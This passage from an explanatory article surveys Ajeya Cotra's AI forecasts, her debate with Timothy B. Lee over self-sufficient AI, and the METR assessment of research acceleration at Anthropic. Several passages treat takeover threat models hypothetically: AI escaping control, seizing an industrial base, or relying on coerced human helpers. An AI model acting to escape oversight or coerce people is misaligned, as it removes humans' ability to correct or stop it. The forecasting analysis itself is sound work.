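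Her colleague Tom suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it. A team is hardly faster than one person on tasks of up to about 20 hours, but on longer tasks the gap could grow quickly. A modest increase in the length of tasks agents can do, measured in team time, would then produce an enormous jump in METR's measure, which uses the time one person needs. This made the time horizon at the end of 2026 very hard to forecast, and meant that a horizon of several hundred hours would be less impressive than it sounded.

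### How the 2026 forecasts stand

All of Cotra's forecasts for the year resolve on 31 December 2026. These are the measurable ones from January:

| Measure | Latest figure in January 2026 | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | none given |
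| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points |

METR has since built much longer tasks. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says that some of these abilities were still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart.

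If that rate held for ten months, METR's February estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would grow to about 68 hours in December. Even the bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, would grow to about 30, which is above the January forecast. To exceed 100 hours, as Cotra guessed in March, the horizon would have to start above 12 hours or double at least every 3.3 months. She had also noted in January that new tasks would change the mix METR was testing, so a horizon measured on them isn't strictly comparable with the figures she started from.

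The new tests also included work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Cotra's forecast covers only software, where a computer can usually check the answer, so even if it is correct, it is little evidence of how well models can make this kind of judgement.

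For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, she simply extended the trend of 15.5 points a year. A score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but she expected closer to 80% because progress tends to slow as scores approach the maximum.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an earlier speed-up to the reasoning models of 2024, and warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Progress then seems to have quickened again. A METR study of Anthropic, summarised by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra's trend came largely from before this second speed-up. If the best score on the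 index rose even 1.3 times as fast, it would gain about 20 points in the year instead of the 15 she forecast. The study covers only Anthropic, though, and its estimate is very uncertain.

The revenue forecast has not resolved yet. Cotra described her median of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. Fivefold growth, which was her best guess at the true growth during 2025, would have meant about $150 billion, so her median was lower than her reasoning implied. Her range covered growth from a doubling to almost tenfold.

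She started from a poll by David Shor, in which 24% of people were unsure, when she forecast that optimists about AI would still slightly outnumber pessimists. The poll had surprised her, because she often heard worries about jobs, artists and the environment. She thought AI products were good enough to keep opinion roughly where it was, but she left more room for a fall than for a rise.

She also listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. The first list included organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, but none had solved its hardest problem. The second list included organising a wedding for 100 guests and writing, from scratch, a paper good enough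 for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

The two lists cover the same five areas at different levels of difficulty. In video games, she expected AI to play Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, but not to match the best players of Slay the Spire 2, a complicated game that wasn't out yet. In film, she expected AI to make a fairly coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt, but not a short film of over ten minutes that she would struggle to tell from a festival entry.

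Cotra had 80% confidence in each prediction, so she expected to get about one of the five on each list wrong. A single miss on either list therefore wouldn't show that she was overconfident. Some of the tasks are expensive to test because she allowed the AI to spend about as much as a person would charge for the same work. Where a direct test is impractical, she planned to rely on the judgement of friends who understand the latest systems well, so part of her score will depend on their opinion.

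## What dates does she give now, and for which milestones?

Since late 2025 Cotra has given dates for several new milestones, some easier than the remote-jobs milestone of the 2023 dialogue and some much harder. She gave the first in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. They recorded it on 20 October 2025, and it came out in February 2026. Cotra said that top-human-expert-dominating AI (TEDAI), a term she took from Greenblatt, would arrive "probably in the early 2030s". TEDAI is a much higher bar than AI that can replace people in ordinary remote jobs, because it does anything a person can do from a computer, such as programming or remote virology work, better than the best human expert in that field.

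She also recalled a 2024 panel at DealBook, a business conference in New York. The moderator asked whether AI that can do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight panellists raised their hands, but she didn't because her timelines were somewhat longer. Eight of the ten panellists then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade, which she found hard to reconcile with their first answer. When she pressed some of them, they switched to a weaker definition of AGI and said it more or less existed already.

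### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra told Wiblin that within a year or two of TEDAI, AI might control enough machinery to do all the work of making more AI, from gathering raw materials to running chip factories. On 5 January 2026, in *Self-sufficient AI*, she defined this milestone as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep multiplying if every human suddenly died. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that such a set might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten, which puts her median no later than early 2036. That fits her date for TEDAI plus a year or two for the robots.

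She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would also destroy itself. The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, so an AI that could run the power plants wouldn't count if people still ran them. Cotra doubted that the deployment requirement would add more than a couple of years, because AI companies are already automating their own work as fast as they can.

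She debated the date with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published by Asterisk magazine. Lee's median is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years at under 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Lee argued mainly from robots he had reported on. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still haven't. Lee suspected the reason was a mix of repairs, human upkeep and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix. He expected another 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid robot with all the abilities of a human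 body and hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that these aren't very useful mainly because they have bad brains. If she is right, better AI would make existing bodies useful, and the remaining question is how quickly factories can make more. She thought an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If factories started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled output every year, they would make about 10 million a year after a decade.

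Lee also sees robots' bodies as a problem. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body works for decades with little maintenance. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however good its software. He argued that for most tasks it is cheaper to bolt a specialised machine to the floor and pay someone to carry parts to it, so companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job and keep a person for the rest.

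Starship's delivery robots are some evidence against Cotra's view that intelligence is the main bottleneck, because according to Lee they spread slowly even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. But delivering lunches was never very profitable, and Cotra expects much stronger demand for machines that help make AI chips.

The two also disagreed about chip factories. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable, and that by then AI might also be good at working out unfamiliar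 tasks by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure about the profits, since replacing a factory's staff saves their salaries but may not produce chips any faster. Cotra said the gain would come from building more factories. AI companies were already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of their chips.

Cotra and Lee disagreed less about a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when, for example, a machine breaks down at a mine in Chile. Cotra thought thousands might eventually be enough. She guessed that sustaining today's AI also takes tens of millions of people, and she wanted someone to measure that number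 and track how fast it shrinks. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

Cotra also thought AI might skip ordinary robots. A superintelligent system could instead direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out, but thought it might take decades.

The two sides disagree partly because they rely on different periods of history. Cotra had told Wiblin that people who expect slow change point to 150 years of roughly 2% growth in the richest economies, which electricity, television and computers did not noticeably raise. People who expect fast change, including Cotra, look further back, to growth of perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and see no reason why 2% should be a ceiling. Lee argued from robots, not growth statistics, but like those who expect slow change, he was allowing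 for delays that nobody can list in advance.

Lee said he would move towards Cotra's date if the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, rose rapidly. Cotra said she would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if machines of some kind didn't take over more of the work of making chips and generating power.

### Long shots for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra gave probabilities for four extreme outcomes by the end of the year. She gave 10% to near-full automation of AI research and development, meaning that the leading AI company's progress would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff. She gave 5% to TEDAI, 2.5% to self-sufficient AI, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control, in which AI systems would be operating outside anyone's control and even the US military could not stop them.

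The probabilities get smaller because each outcome mostly depends on an earlier one. In the main path to TEDAI that Cotra described on Planned Obsolescence, a company automates its AI research around the middle of 2026, and the automated researchers improve AI so quickly that TEDAI arrives by December. TEDAI might then work out how to run everything it needs with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots now made, or with other existing machines.

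If those were the only paths, her numbers would imply a 50% chance of TEDAI given automated research, and a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI given TEDAI. The first figure would have to be higher for a company that automated its research in June, because the 10% also covers automation in December, too late for the later milestones to follow. Loss of control also requires the superhuman AI to be misaligned and to want to escape. It needn't come after self-sufficiency, since an AI might seize an industrial base as part of its escape.

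Cotra thought that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen in 2026. In January, she expected research to slow to a stop if AI agents had to do all of it. She raised her software forecasts in March but still expected this in April.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

By then she had become unhappy with her 25% threshold. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, published on 3 April 2026, she wrote that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a change in its definition can easily double or triple their median. Nothing special happens at 25%, so she replaced it with three thresholds that mark real changes in how much a field depends on people:

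| Threshold | Definition | Her guess for AI research, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | With all humans gone, machines can still make some progress, however slowly | In the next couple of years, so by about 2028 |
| Parity | Removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the humans | Perhaps another couple of years, so around 2030 |
| Supremacy | Removing the humans would speed progress up | Within another year, so around 2031 |

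Farming shows why a very useful machine may still fall short of adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because no one would operate the machines. AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but the person adds expense without improving the play.

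Cotra said on Planned Obsolescence that she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. Nobody would know, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. Parity would matter far more, since it would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands. Even at parity, people could still be better at many important parts of the work. Her old 25% threshold falls somewhere beyond parity.

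The other three milestones apply the same thresholds to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Cotra expected them to follow once AI could learn new skills from far less data and companies had built enough robots. Production adequacy is close to self-sufficient AI. Production supremacy is well beyond that point, when human involvement would hinder any physical goal with a measurable result, such as mining ore or launching something into space.

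### The November evidence from Anthropic

Seven months later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which Cotra saw as evidence that these dates might be too late. METR published the estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted material.

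The next day, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she called this the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic had just said that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires the pace of progress to double, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

She then worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all the extra speed, so they must improve more than twice as fast. Cotra calculated 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is correct if algorithms used to provide between half and two-thirds of the growth. She widened the range to between 2 and 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are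 uncertain.

Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She used a simple model in which the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute hasn't grown unusually fast, labour must have increased 4 to 9 times, the square of 2 to 3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore arrived at roughly 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

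In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. This would lower Cotra's estimate, because in her formula the required boost to labour would be half as large if experiment compute were twice what the old trend implied.

Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This is a conditional calculation, not her median. But the evidence made her take much earlier dates seriously, so she would probably give earlier dates now than she did in April.

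The extrapolation could fail because of a shortage of chips, the reason Cotra's critic gave in 2022. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin suggested that Anthropic might replace all its staff with AI and only double the speed of its research. METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, but one could still appear as the pace increases.

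None of this means that the outcome to which Cotra gave 10% in January has happened. Wiblin noted that, according to Anthropic, Claude was already writing 80% of the company's code, but coding is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what the staff do. METR estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress, whereas Cotra's forecast concerns how much that progress would slow without people. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project infers from METR's figures, removing it would slow Anthropic by about 41%. AI research there would have reached parity only if firing every researcher slowed progress by less than that, and the January forecast requires a slowdown of under 25%.

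### Other forecasters

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their dates much earlier after METR's report, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The project defines a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. This is almost the same comparison as Cotra's research parity, but the bar is slightly higher because it assumes the best humans. The project's definition of TEDAI is also close to hers.

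In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt estimated the chance of "powerful AI" using his own definition, so his figure is only roughly comparable to Cotra's 5% for TEDAI.

| Milestone | Cotra | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Research parity, or superhuman AI researcher | Around 2030 (April 2026) | Lifland and colleagues: probably in 2027 (November 2026) |
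| TEDAI | Early 2030s (October 2025) | Lifland and colleagues: 35% to 65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| TEDAI, or Greenblatt's powerful AI | 5% by the end of 2026 (January 2026) | Greenblatt: about 6% by early 2027 |

Cotra's date for research parity is about three years later than that of Lifland and colleagues, but she gave it seven months earlier, before the report that most changed their forecast, so the gap overstates how much they disagree now. Greenblatt's 6% and Cotra's 5% are close but not independent, since she commented on his post before it came out. He also helped with the modelling for her November post, which Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that he now expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, whereas he had previously expected it to be a bit slower.

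Lifland and colleagues reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of that year, and their main model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the present acceleration. Extending the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives a later date, mid-2028. But less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the main model had given under a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. They couldn't say with confidence why it had been wrong, so its new dates call for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

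The step from automated AI research to TEDAI is less certain still. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research. AI might automate all of that research and still lack the data to outperform experts in other fields, as people with long timelines often expect. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil still has later dates than Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.
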